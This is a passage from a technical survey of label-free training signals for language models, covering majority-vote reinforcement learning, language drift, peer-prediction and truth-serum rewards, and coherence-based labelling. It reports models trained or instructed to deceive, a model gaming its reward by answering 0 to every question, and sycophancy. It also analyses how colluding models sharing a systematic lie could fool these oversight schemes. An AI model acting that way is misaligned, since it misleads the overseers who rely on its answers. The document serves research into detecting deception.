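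The method often works well at first, because the most common answer is usually right more often than a single sample. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B.

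Longer training can undo these gains. He and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 problems. The model initially matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers, but later its agreement reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five label-free rewards, and the models eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates.

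*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with gold labels as training rewards on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With majority voting, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster, and accuracy levelled off at around update 125. Qwen2.5-7B reached 22% accuracy with majority voting and 63% with gold labels. The 63% is an upper limit, because the gold-label model was trained on the test answers.

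Part of the problem comes from GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 16 samples match the majority answer, each of them scores +1 and the others score −1. If 15 match, each scores only +0.26, while the one that differs scores −3.87, even if it is right. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this penalty grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%, which suppresses the remaining variety in the model's answers.

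### When an early lead becomes permanent

Average accuracy can hide what happens to individual questions. Lin and colleagues followed each problem through training and found that 44.5% were solvable before training and stayed that way. Another 21.6% got worse, and the model learned to solve only 0.7%.

On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 53.8%. Qwen3-4B had started with stable, correct majorities on 74.4% of the problems, so majority voting mostly reinforced right answers.

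The Llama figure is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Accuracy could not have risen that much if the model had ended up wrong every time on all the problems that got worse. Either it still solved many of them some of the time, or the accuracy figure comes from an earlier point in training.

Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no gold labels. It is a collapse in the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer to a question changes from one update to the next. On MATH-500, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it had collapsed. The model rarely recovered on problems where it had got worse.

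Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates on questions that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. With TTRL-Guard, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 AIME rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. These measures give a correct minority answer more time to become the majority, but they cannot identify which answer is correct.

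In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how an answer gets its lead. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as locked in when one option reached a probability of 95%. In one part of the study, they continued training for 300 updates, and none of the 1,792 locked-in answers lost its lead.

Hwang and colleagues describe the early stage as a race between two answers with similar probabilities. Each update uses only a few samples, often eight, so the answer that is slightly behind can win the vote by chance and gain an advantage. In the simplest version of their theory, the chance that the runner-up eventually wins is

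P(Z > gap / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, η is the size of each update, and σ measures the noise from sampling. In their example, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, updates a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. Smaller updates therefore favour the initial leader, whether it is right or wrong.

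In a real network, the answers share weights, so an update that makes a third option less likely can also lower the probability of one of the two leading answers. An answer can therefore start slightly ahead and still be more likely to lose. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to predict the winners. In the main comparisons, the mean squared error of their predictions was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

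Questions also affect one another when a model trains on them together. In sets of 64 questions, the initially leading answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question separately. A change of leader can correct an error, since for one of the models the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

The theory covers single-letter answers. Hwang and colleagues did not test long reasoning, where many solutions can lead to the same answer, or training that penalizes moving away from the original model.

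### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on majority votes corrects some wrong majorities, so the initial majority on a question does not fully determine the result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in its training data. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 updates it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling the unchanged model would have corrected by chance.

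Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches. Each update combines information from 256 questions and changes weights that the model uses for all of them. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The majority answer was wrong for 76 questions in the first batch, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

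This works if the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose the overseer takes gold-label rewards of 0 and 1 and flips each one with probability ε. Flipping all the rewards for a question reverses the direction of its update, so the average update becomes

(1 − 2ε)G,

where G is the update from gold labels. Random errors on 30% of the rewards shrink the average update to 40% of its size but do not change its direction.

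Wilson and colleagues compared random errors with errors from a rule that flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. The table shows how closely the direction of each resulting update matched that of the update from gold labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means the update points away from the gold one. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

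| Approximate share of rewards flipped | Random errors | Errors based on response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses in this experiment, and its update had a match of 0.997. Its mistakes on mathematics problems were mostly specific to individual questions, but Wilson and colleagues expect worse results where many questions share a misconception.

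A systematic lie is the extreme case of errors that follow a rule. Wilson and colleagues state their formula for ε below one half, but the algebra also holds above it. If every yes/no label is inverted, ε is 1 and the update is −G, which trains the model directly away from the truth. The factor 1 − 2ε equals 2t − 1 in the two-model game, where t is the share of honest reports, so the tipping point is again one half.

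He and colleagues trained a model on its majority answers to 32 problems, almost all of which it initially got wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers to these problems were correct, yet the model's accuracy had improved on two other sets of problems. The model may have become more likely to give its most common answer in general, which helps on any question where that answer is right.

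Collapse also depended on the amount of training data. Over 600 updates, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but those trained on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. This seems to conflict with Wilson et al.'s advice to use fresh, varied questions so that errors cancel. However, Wilson et al. analyzed only the first 20 updates, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would if they were unrelated from one update to the next.

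Over those 20 updates, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with gold labels raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training mostly improved the accuracy of a single sample.

### Collapse, entrenched error and inversion

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded a more complete failure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and its performance improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 updates. At update 846, the model's reasoning contained the correct answer to a problem about a sucrose solution, 68.4 grams, and the correct formula for a problem about rotation, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the other samples also answered 0, so it earned the maximum reward. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that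 a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

This failure differs from both an entrenched mistake and a systematic lie, as the table shows.

| Failure | Final answers | What a reader who knew the rule could recover from them | Observed in these majority-vote experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The same answer to every question | Nothing | Yes, by Rahman and colleagues |
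| Entrenched honest error | The model's own favourite answer, which is wrong on some questions | Only what the model got right | Yes, by Lin and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues |
| Systematic inversion | A fixed relabelling of the private signal | Everything in the private signal | No |

The lack of observed inversions is weak evidence that training cannot produce them. These experiments started on the honest side of the tipping point, because their models already used words and numbers in the ordinary way. Most also used mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Inverting those answers would require a rule such as reversing the sign of every number, which a model is unlikely to discover by chance. A better test would start with a model that inverts most of its yes/no answers and then reward it for agreement.

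Rahman and colleagues tested a different change in the starting point. Training with majority voting improved only models with extra mathematical pretraining, and other models eventually failed. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked solutions. After this preparation, majority voting substantially improved the model's performance. Preparing the model on the same problems with only the correct final answers did not have that effect.

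He et al. use the collapse to measure how good a starting point is. They trained seven models with majority voting until fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those from gold labels. This took between 14 and 195 updates, and the models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from later training with gold labels.

### When words change their meaning

Researchers have seen models that began with ordinary language gradually change how they used it, which they call language drift. Most of the basic experiments date from 2017 to 2020, before today's large language models.

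In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two agents on human negotiations and then rewarded them for the deals they reached. When both agents continued to learn, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed while the other learned. This is like holding t₂ at 1 in the two-model game, so that the first model always earns more by being honest.

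In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela set up a game in which one agent translated a French sentence into English and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. During the game, the reward depended only on the German. The German translations improved, but the intermediate sentences became worse as English.

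The reward allowed this because the second agent could learn whatever code the first one used. If the first agent began using the English word "dog" for cats, the second could learn to translate it as "Katze", the German for cat. The German sentence would still be right, but an English reader would misunderstand the message. Honest reporting is stable in the two-model game because agreement falls if only one model changes how it reports. But in the translation game, the two agents could move away from ordinary English in small steps, each adjusting to the other.

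Lee, Cho and Kiela tried two ways to prevent the drift. They rewarded English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, which helped to keep the sentences grammatical. Because a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing, they also required the English to match a picture of the scene, which tied the words to something outside the agents' own messages. Using both methods worked best.

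In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues described a remedy for language drift that doesn't use pictures. They repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy briefly on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved performance in both the translation game and a simple signalling game based on David Lewis's. The agents still needed to start with human language, because the method had no other source for what the words meant.

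Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman took another approach the same year in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A language model trained on ordinary text proposed several messages, and the task reward taught the agent which one to choose. Agents trained this way communicated with people better than agents trained with the other methods tested. The approach limited the agent to messages the language model might produce, but the agent could still use a normal sentence to mean something unusual to its partner.

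Language model developers often use a penalty that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of the original model. In experiments by He and colleagues, varying the strength of this penalty did not prevent the eventual decline. The penalty also preserves whatever habits the model started with. A model that already inverted its answers would lose reward for becoming honest, just as an honest model would for starting to invert.

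## Peer-prediction rewards applied to language models

In the translation game, English words could change meaning because the second agent kept learning to read whatever the first one wrote. An overseer might prevent this by using a reader that doesn't learn. Qiu and colleagues use such a model, which they call the expert, to help score language models, and they kept its weights fixed in all of their experiments.

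### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, called the participants, answer the same question. The overseer picks one participant as the source and another as the target, and the scoring then takes three steps.

1. The expert reads the question and estimates how likely the target's exact answer is.
2. The expert reads the source's answer as well and makes the estimate again.
3. The source earns log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

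The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The overseer repeats this for every pair and every expert, and each participant's final score is the average of its scores as a source. Participants are not scored as targets, but they don't know which role they have, so they cannot choose to answer honestly only when they are the source.

A language model gives a probability to each word or part of a word in turn, so the expert can score free text as well as single letters. The answers in these experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning. The score therefore depends mostly on how predictable the reasoning is, and only a little on the final answer.

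In the running example, the two models agree 68% of the time. If the expert's predictions match that rate, a source receives log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 bits when the target agrees with it and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 bits when the target doesn't. The average is 0.096 bits, which is the mutual information between the two reports.

For training, the overseer pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other.

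### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, if all participants and experts share the same prior, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. This allows ties, and because the proof relies on the data processing inequality, a shared relabelling does tie with honesty. They explain that in equilibrium the expert interprets each report according to the rule that produced it. If both models invert their answers, the expert interprets "no" as yes, and each model still earns 0.096 bits.

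The proof that honesty has the highest payoff covers only the participants. Experts receive a separate reward for accurate predictions, which would be higher if the participants became more predictable. In the running example, an expert averages −1.90 bits per pair when the models are honest and 0 when both always say yes, which is also an equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts on this reward, but doing so would give the experts an incentive to favor predictable, uninformative answers.

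*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes another label-free method for language models. The method uses the determinant reward, and its proof has the same exception for reports that permute the signal.

Real models don't share a prior. Theorem 2 of Qiu and colleagues shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the priors of participants and experts come from the same distribution and both groups are large enough. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, and neither the link between two answers nor the disagreement between two agents can change a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. To ensure with 95% confidence that nobody gains more than 0.1 nats by lying, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. (A nat is 1.44 bits, so this tolerance is larger than the whole honest score in the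 running example.) The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Theorem 2 also doesn't compare honesty with other equilibria, so it doesn't address shared lies.

### What a fixed reader adds

An expert that never adapts penalizes a model that inverts alone. It keeps predicting that the two reports will match, so a lone inverter's reward averages −0.296 bits. An expert that learned the inversion would give that model the full 0.096 bits. Like an agreement reward, a fixed expert does not penalize inversion when both models invert.

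In the running example, an expert with some knowledge of the subject does worse than one with none, even though it could notice that the answers are wrong. The table shows a participant's average reward, in bits, when the expert forms its own opinion on each question, with errors independent of the participants', and assumes that the participants are honest.

| Expert's own accuracy | Both participants honest | Only one inverts | Both invert |
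|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.096 | −0.296 | 0.096 |
| 60% | 0.090 | −0.282 | 0.112 |
| 80% | 0.049 | −0.172 | 0.220 |

With an expert as accurate as the participants, the joint lie earns more than four times as much as the truth because of the term that the score subtracts. If this expert's own answer is yes, it already predicts that each participant will say yes, so two participants who both say yes earn only 0.17 bits, while two who both say no earn 0.64. Honest participants agree with each other and the expert on 52% of questions, and agree with each other against the expert on 16%. When both participants invert their answers, these percentages swap, so they earn the higher score on 52% of questions and the lower one on 16%.

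This is consistent with Theorem 1, because a fixed expert predicts inverting models poorly and so isn't playing an equilibrium strategy. An expert that learned the inversion would reduce the joint liars' reward to the honest level in each row. A fixed expert therefore lowers the reward for a model that starts lying alone, but it can raise the reward for a lie once models share it. To use the expert's knowledge against a shared lie, the overseer would have to reward answers for agreeing with the expert's opinion. The expert would then be acting as a judge, which works only as far as the judge can be trusted on the question.

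Free text gives honest participants an advantage that they lack in the yes/no example, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two models that each invent a false capital of Australia may say Sydney and Melbourne, and then neither lie helps the expert predict the other. But if the models shared a rule, such as always defending the opposite of the correct conclusion, the expert could still use one model's lies to predict the other's.

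In practice, the expert's reading isn't completely fixed either. Before each prediction, Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers. A language model can pick up a pattern from such examples without any change to its weights. Three pairs of yes/no answers would reveal little. If the expert initially gives a 1% chance that the source inverts, three disagreements in a row raise this to only about 9%. But three pairs of long answers could show quite clearly that the source argues for the opposite of what the target believes, and the expert could then use the source's lies as evidence.

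### Recovering accuracy with a very small expert

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the damage by training it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and the DPO training did not use the correct answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller than the model being trained.

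This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model, which was already honest.

However, the repair depended on having honest peers. Four copies of Llama took part in the scoring, and only one was instructed to deceive, so truthful answers had other truthful answers to match. This corresponds to starting on the honest side of the tipping point in the two-model game. The experiment shows that honest peers can move a dishonest model back toward honesty, but it doesn't show what would happen if most of the peers had also received the deceptive training.

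### Weaker experts and stronger participants

Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model, the participants, either honest or deceptive instructions. They scored the answers using an expert model and measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Deception became easier to detect as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and peer prediction still worked when the participant was over 100 times larger.

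They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness's honesty matters more to a juror who can't work out the answer alone, because that juror has to rely on the witness. The table two subsections earlier partly supports this explanation, since the difference between honesty and lone inversion shrinks from 0.39 bits to 0.22 as the expert becomes more accurate.

With larger experts, wrong answers can even score higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues had four models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights answer questions, then calculated the correlation between the answers' scores and their correctness.

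| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome tend to be low even for a good score. This explains why the correlations are small, but not the negative signs. Shared mistakes are a possible cause. In the running example, two models that agree on an error the 80% expert rated unlikely receive 0.64 bits, while two that agree on the right answer, which it rated likely, receive 0.17. If models often make the same mistakes, a more accurate expert could end up rewarding those mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

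Averaging over whole subjects gave higher correlations, 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. The correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer who used the scores to compare models on general knowledge would tend to prefer the less accurate ones.

The tests with only two participants, one honest and one deceptive, are harder to interpret. The honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The results did not follow the size gap closely: one of the best, 81%, came from an expert with 7 billion weights and participants with 1.5 billion. In theory, the two answers should have tied. For an expert with consistent probabilities, the score is

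log [ Pr(A and B) / (Pr(A) Pr(B)) ],

which is the same whether A predicts B or B predicts A. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed source can help the expert to predict a poorly informed target but not the reverse. With ideal probabilities, the help is equal in both directions. The honest answer's advantage must therefore come from the way real experts depart from the ideal, or from a detail of the published algorithm, which also scores how well each answer predicts itself. Either could be useful in practice, but the theorem guarantees neither.

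### When more of the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction works only because most participants are honest and honest answers resemble one another. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three different models, and still found that smaller experts were better at detecting deception. They found the same trend with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval, without any instruction to deceive.

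They also varied the share of deceivers directly, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows which kind of participant scored higher.

| Deceivers among the four | Mistral-7B expert | SmolLM-360M expert |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest | Honest |
| Two | Deceptive | Honest |
| Three | Deceptive | Mixed results |

With the Mistral expert, training on these scores would have taught the models to deceive once half of them were already deceiving, the same threshold as in the two-model game. The smaller expert did better, in line with the other results on size, but with three deceivers it no longer consistently favored honesty.

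A further test with the smaller expert held the other participants' answers fixed and compared what one participant earned for honest and deceptive answers. Honesty earned more overall, even when three of the four participants were deceiving. If the deceivers had shared a relabelling, a lone honest model would have lost reward. They probably did not share one because the instructions asked for false but extremely convincing answers and left each copy to invent its own. The experiments therefore tested uncoordinated lying by several models, which is easier to detect than a systematic lie.

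Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern deception by a single participant, and they call collusion "a challenging problem that requires further research". They also state that the method may fail to detect deceivers who form a majority. They hope for guarantees like those in distributed computing, where a system keeps working if no more than a certain share of its parts are faulty. Such a guarantee would still assume that enough participants are honest.

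### The Bayesian Truth Serum against sycophancy

An overseer can use many samples from one model in place of several participants and an expert. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They had a model answer each true/false question 64 times, always after a user had stated an opinion, and predict each time what percentage of people would answer "true". They scored the 64 responses against one another with the Bayesian Truth Serum and used the scores as rewards in GRPO.

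Training SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 800 questions reduced how often the user's opinion changed its answer, from 23% to 4% of 100 other test questions. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. Training the same model with gold labels gave similar results, with the opinion changing 5% of answers and accuracy in its presence rising by 17 points instead of 13.

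This reward should be able to detect sycophancy. A sycophantic response repeats the user's opinion whatever the private signal is, so two different signals lead to the same report and information is lost. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, such a response earns strictly less on average than an honest one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic too.

Another of their theorems considers a group in which every response turns its private signal into an answer by the same rule, possibly a random one, and predicts the resulting answers as well as possible. In a very large group, no such rule gets a higher information score than honesty, and the score is strictly lower if two different signals can lead to the same answer. Always agreeing with the user and tossing a coin both score zero. In the running example, inverting one answer in ten at random lowers the information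 score from 0.18 to 0.11 bits.

The theorem allows rules from which a reader could recover the signal. Yes/no questions have two such rules, honesty and inversion, and Mytsyk and colleagues write that "the reward is indifferent between telling the truth and inverting it". The rule also needs to stay the same only within a group of answers, and each group answers a single question. A model could therefore answer one question honestly, invert all 64 answers to the next, and earn the maximum information score on both.

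Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the starting point favours honesty. A model trained to follow instructions begins close to truthful reporting, and every mixture of honesty and inversion earns less than either alone, so moving towards inversion would first lower its reward. The actual training pressure comes from comparisons within a group, and a shared inversion swaps the information scores of "yes" and "no". A model that begins by inverting most of its answers would therefore lose reward on its remaining honest ones.

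It is less certain that the theory explains the fall in sycophancy. When Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on the response's answer, sycophancy still fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 before. They cannot explain this. With only the information score, the model ended up giving one answer to everything. They also tried Robust BTS, a variant with a stronger guarantee for small groups, and it did not reduce sycophancy significantly. Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee and requires no predictions, reduced it by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the successful rewards worked because they give rarer answers a higher reward, although they note that the failed ones may just have been noisier.

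The result also varied between models. On the same test, sycophancy rose in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B by amounts small enough to be chance. It fell by 9 points in Phi-3, but only after the researchers had used the correct answers to choose a version of the model from before it collapsed onto one answer. In a separate test with repeated pressure from the user, all five models held their positions for longer, although the gain was not statistically significant for two of them. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

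Mytsyk and colleagues state that their results "say nothing about correctness". The reward pushes a model towards the answer best supported by what it has learned. Accuracy rose because SmolLM3 had already learned most of the correct answers, but sycophancy kept it from giving some of them. If it had learned wrong answers, the same training would have preserved them.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

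To estimate total variation, Robertson and Koyejo use real pairs of texts, such as two summaries of one news article, and mixed pairs, such as summaries of two different articles. A language model accepts the pairs that seem to share a source, and the score is

(share of real pairs accepted) + (share of mixed pairs rejected) − 1.

The score is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. In the running example, if the overseer accepts a pair whenever the two reports match, it accepts 68% of real pairs and rejects 50% of mixed ones, for a score of 0.18. This is half of the total variation calculated earlier, because Robertson and Koyejo's definition divides by two. If both models invert their reports, the score is still 0.18.

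They tested this on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, giving the models that wrote the texts about 30 sets of instructions. Some were to write a faithful text or change the style. Others were to distort the text, for example by altering facts, leaving things out, reversing the emotional tone or hinting at a conspiracy, and a few were to do lazy work. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one distorted or lazy text. AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 for translations and summaries, but only 0.54 for the reviews. It averaged 0.73 over all ten datasets, compared with 0.66 for a judge that could see the original text.

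The difference was larger when the researchers tampered with the texts. They changed the case of every fifth letter, added formatting tags, padded the text with a row of X's, or inserted short codes at regular intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, the AUC of the total-variation score stayed between 0.71 and 0.76. A judge that didn't see the original scored between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing, and a judge that saw it scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The judges may have scored low partly because Robertson and Koyejo used GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller comparison using Llama-3.3-70B and untampered texts, a judge that saw the original separated good texts from bad ones more clearly than the total-variation score did.

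All four kinds of tampering changed the surface of the text without changing its claims. The distorted texts contained false claims, but the AUC always compared them with a faithful partner, so each was like the lone inverter in the running example. Robertson and Koyejo did not compare pairs of faithful texts with pairs that shared the same lie. They also did not test models that add shared details purely to raise the score. The data processing inequality does not cover that case because such details need not come from processing the private signal.

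Even a single distorted text can be hard to detect if it keeps the right names and topics. News summaries with altered facts scored 0.37, well below the 0.70 for faithful summaries, but those with invented hints of a conspiracy scored 0.62, close to the 0.64 for summaries written by people. The scientific reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.893, and faithful ones scored 0.901. A review that reverses a paper's main finding still discusses the same experiment, so "yes" is a reasonable answer when a model is asked only whether two reviews concern the same paper.

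## Labels chosen for mutual predictability under a pretrained model

Peer prediction scores one answer by its relation to another, whereas Wen and colleagues' internal coherence maximization (ICM) scores a whole set of true-or-false labels by how well a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. ICM then trains the model on the highest-scoring set it finds. On several tasks, this worked about as well as training on gold labels. But swapping "true" and "false" throughout a label set leaves the labels just as consistent with one another. ICM avoids the swapped set mainly because the pretrained model already associates the two words with their ordinary meanings.

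### How ICM scores and searches

ICM turns each task into a list of claims. A claim might be a mathematics problem with a proposed solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". To score a set of labels D, the model reads all the labelled claims except one and gives a probability to the label of the remaining one. Repeating this for every claim gives the mutual predictability

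P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α is a weight that Wen and colleagues first set to 50 and sometimes lowered to 20 or 30.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible label sets, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
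2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. Otherwise it keeps the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger losses and falls as the search goes on.

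The search can revise earlier labels, so it can correct early mistakes. It needs to start with labels on only a few claims. With no labels, the model did little better than guessing, and when Wen and colleagues started with random labels on every claim, the search often got stuck.

Uniform labels also score well on mutual predictability. In Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), four models gave a nonsense word a probability above 92% as the next label after eight examples that all had that label. A uniform set therefore loses only about 0.08 nats per label, while correct labels that the model predicts with 80% confidence lose 0.22. Ordinary words had a similar effect. Qwen3-8B still recognized 42% of descriptions of dogs when seven of eight examples were labelled "cat", but none when all eight were.

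The logical rules exclude uniform labels by requiring different labels for opposite claims, such as "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A". Without this requirement, ICM almost always ended up with uniform labels on Alpaca, a dataset of pairs of assistant responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and removing the requirement there lowered accuracy only moderately.

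### Results against human and gold labels

Wen and colleagues compared labels from ICM, the datasets themselves, and the commercial model GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from each set.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
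| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Which blogger is the man | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. So ICM predicted the majority label better than training on individual labels did.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the Llama models' performance depended only on how accurate the labels were. They gave the models example labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors in random places, and the models did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors fit it too, and training on them would reinforce the model's existing misconceptions.

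Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the assistant on its scores for 250,000 episodes. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant about equal on average to one whose reward model was trained on production-grade human labels. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the results, *Unsupervised Elicitation* reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

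The two Sonnet reward models differed more in accuracy. The one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most reward models scored close to chance.

### What separates the right labels from their mirror image

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Opposite claims need different labels, which leaves four of the 16 possible label sets. In one of these, honesty and hacking tests are labeled more harmless than their alternatives, and in another, lying and writing correct code are. No single idea explains either of these two sets, so their labels are hard to predict from each other.

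The other two sets are the correct labels and the same labels with every "True" and "False" swapped. In the swapped set, "True" always marks the more harmful act, so a reader who noticed the pattern could predict every label. Wen and colleagues attribute the correct set's higher score to the model's understanding of harmlessness.

Without such an understanding, the two sets would tie. If the labels were "foo" and "bar" and the model treated the two words alike, swapping them throughout the prompt would also swap their probabilities, so each label would be as predictable as before. ICM's logical rules break this tie only where a problem has two or more different wrong answers, since the mirror image would mark them all as true, which the rules forbid. In a comparison between two responses, only the meanings of the label words can separate the two sets.

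Researchers can measure how strongly a model holds to those meanings by showing it examples with swapped labels and checking how it labels the next item. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the older results. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models mostly ignored the swapped labels and answered according to the ordinary meanings, while large models could follow the examples.

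In the newest test, reported in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Gao and Gao showed Qwen3 models of four sizes twelve labelled sentences and asked them to label another. The tasks were simple, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. In half of the prompts with meaningful labels, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels, so that "animal" marked the sentences about food. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. The last two columns convert the average margins into probabilities, assuming that the model chooses only between the two labels.

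| Model size (weights) | Margin, ordinary labels (nats) | Margin, exchanged labels (nats) | Probability of fitting the examples, ordinary | Probability of fitting the examples, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 90% | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 96% | 53% |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 99.9% | 74% |

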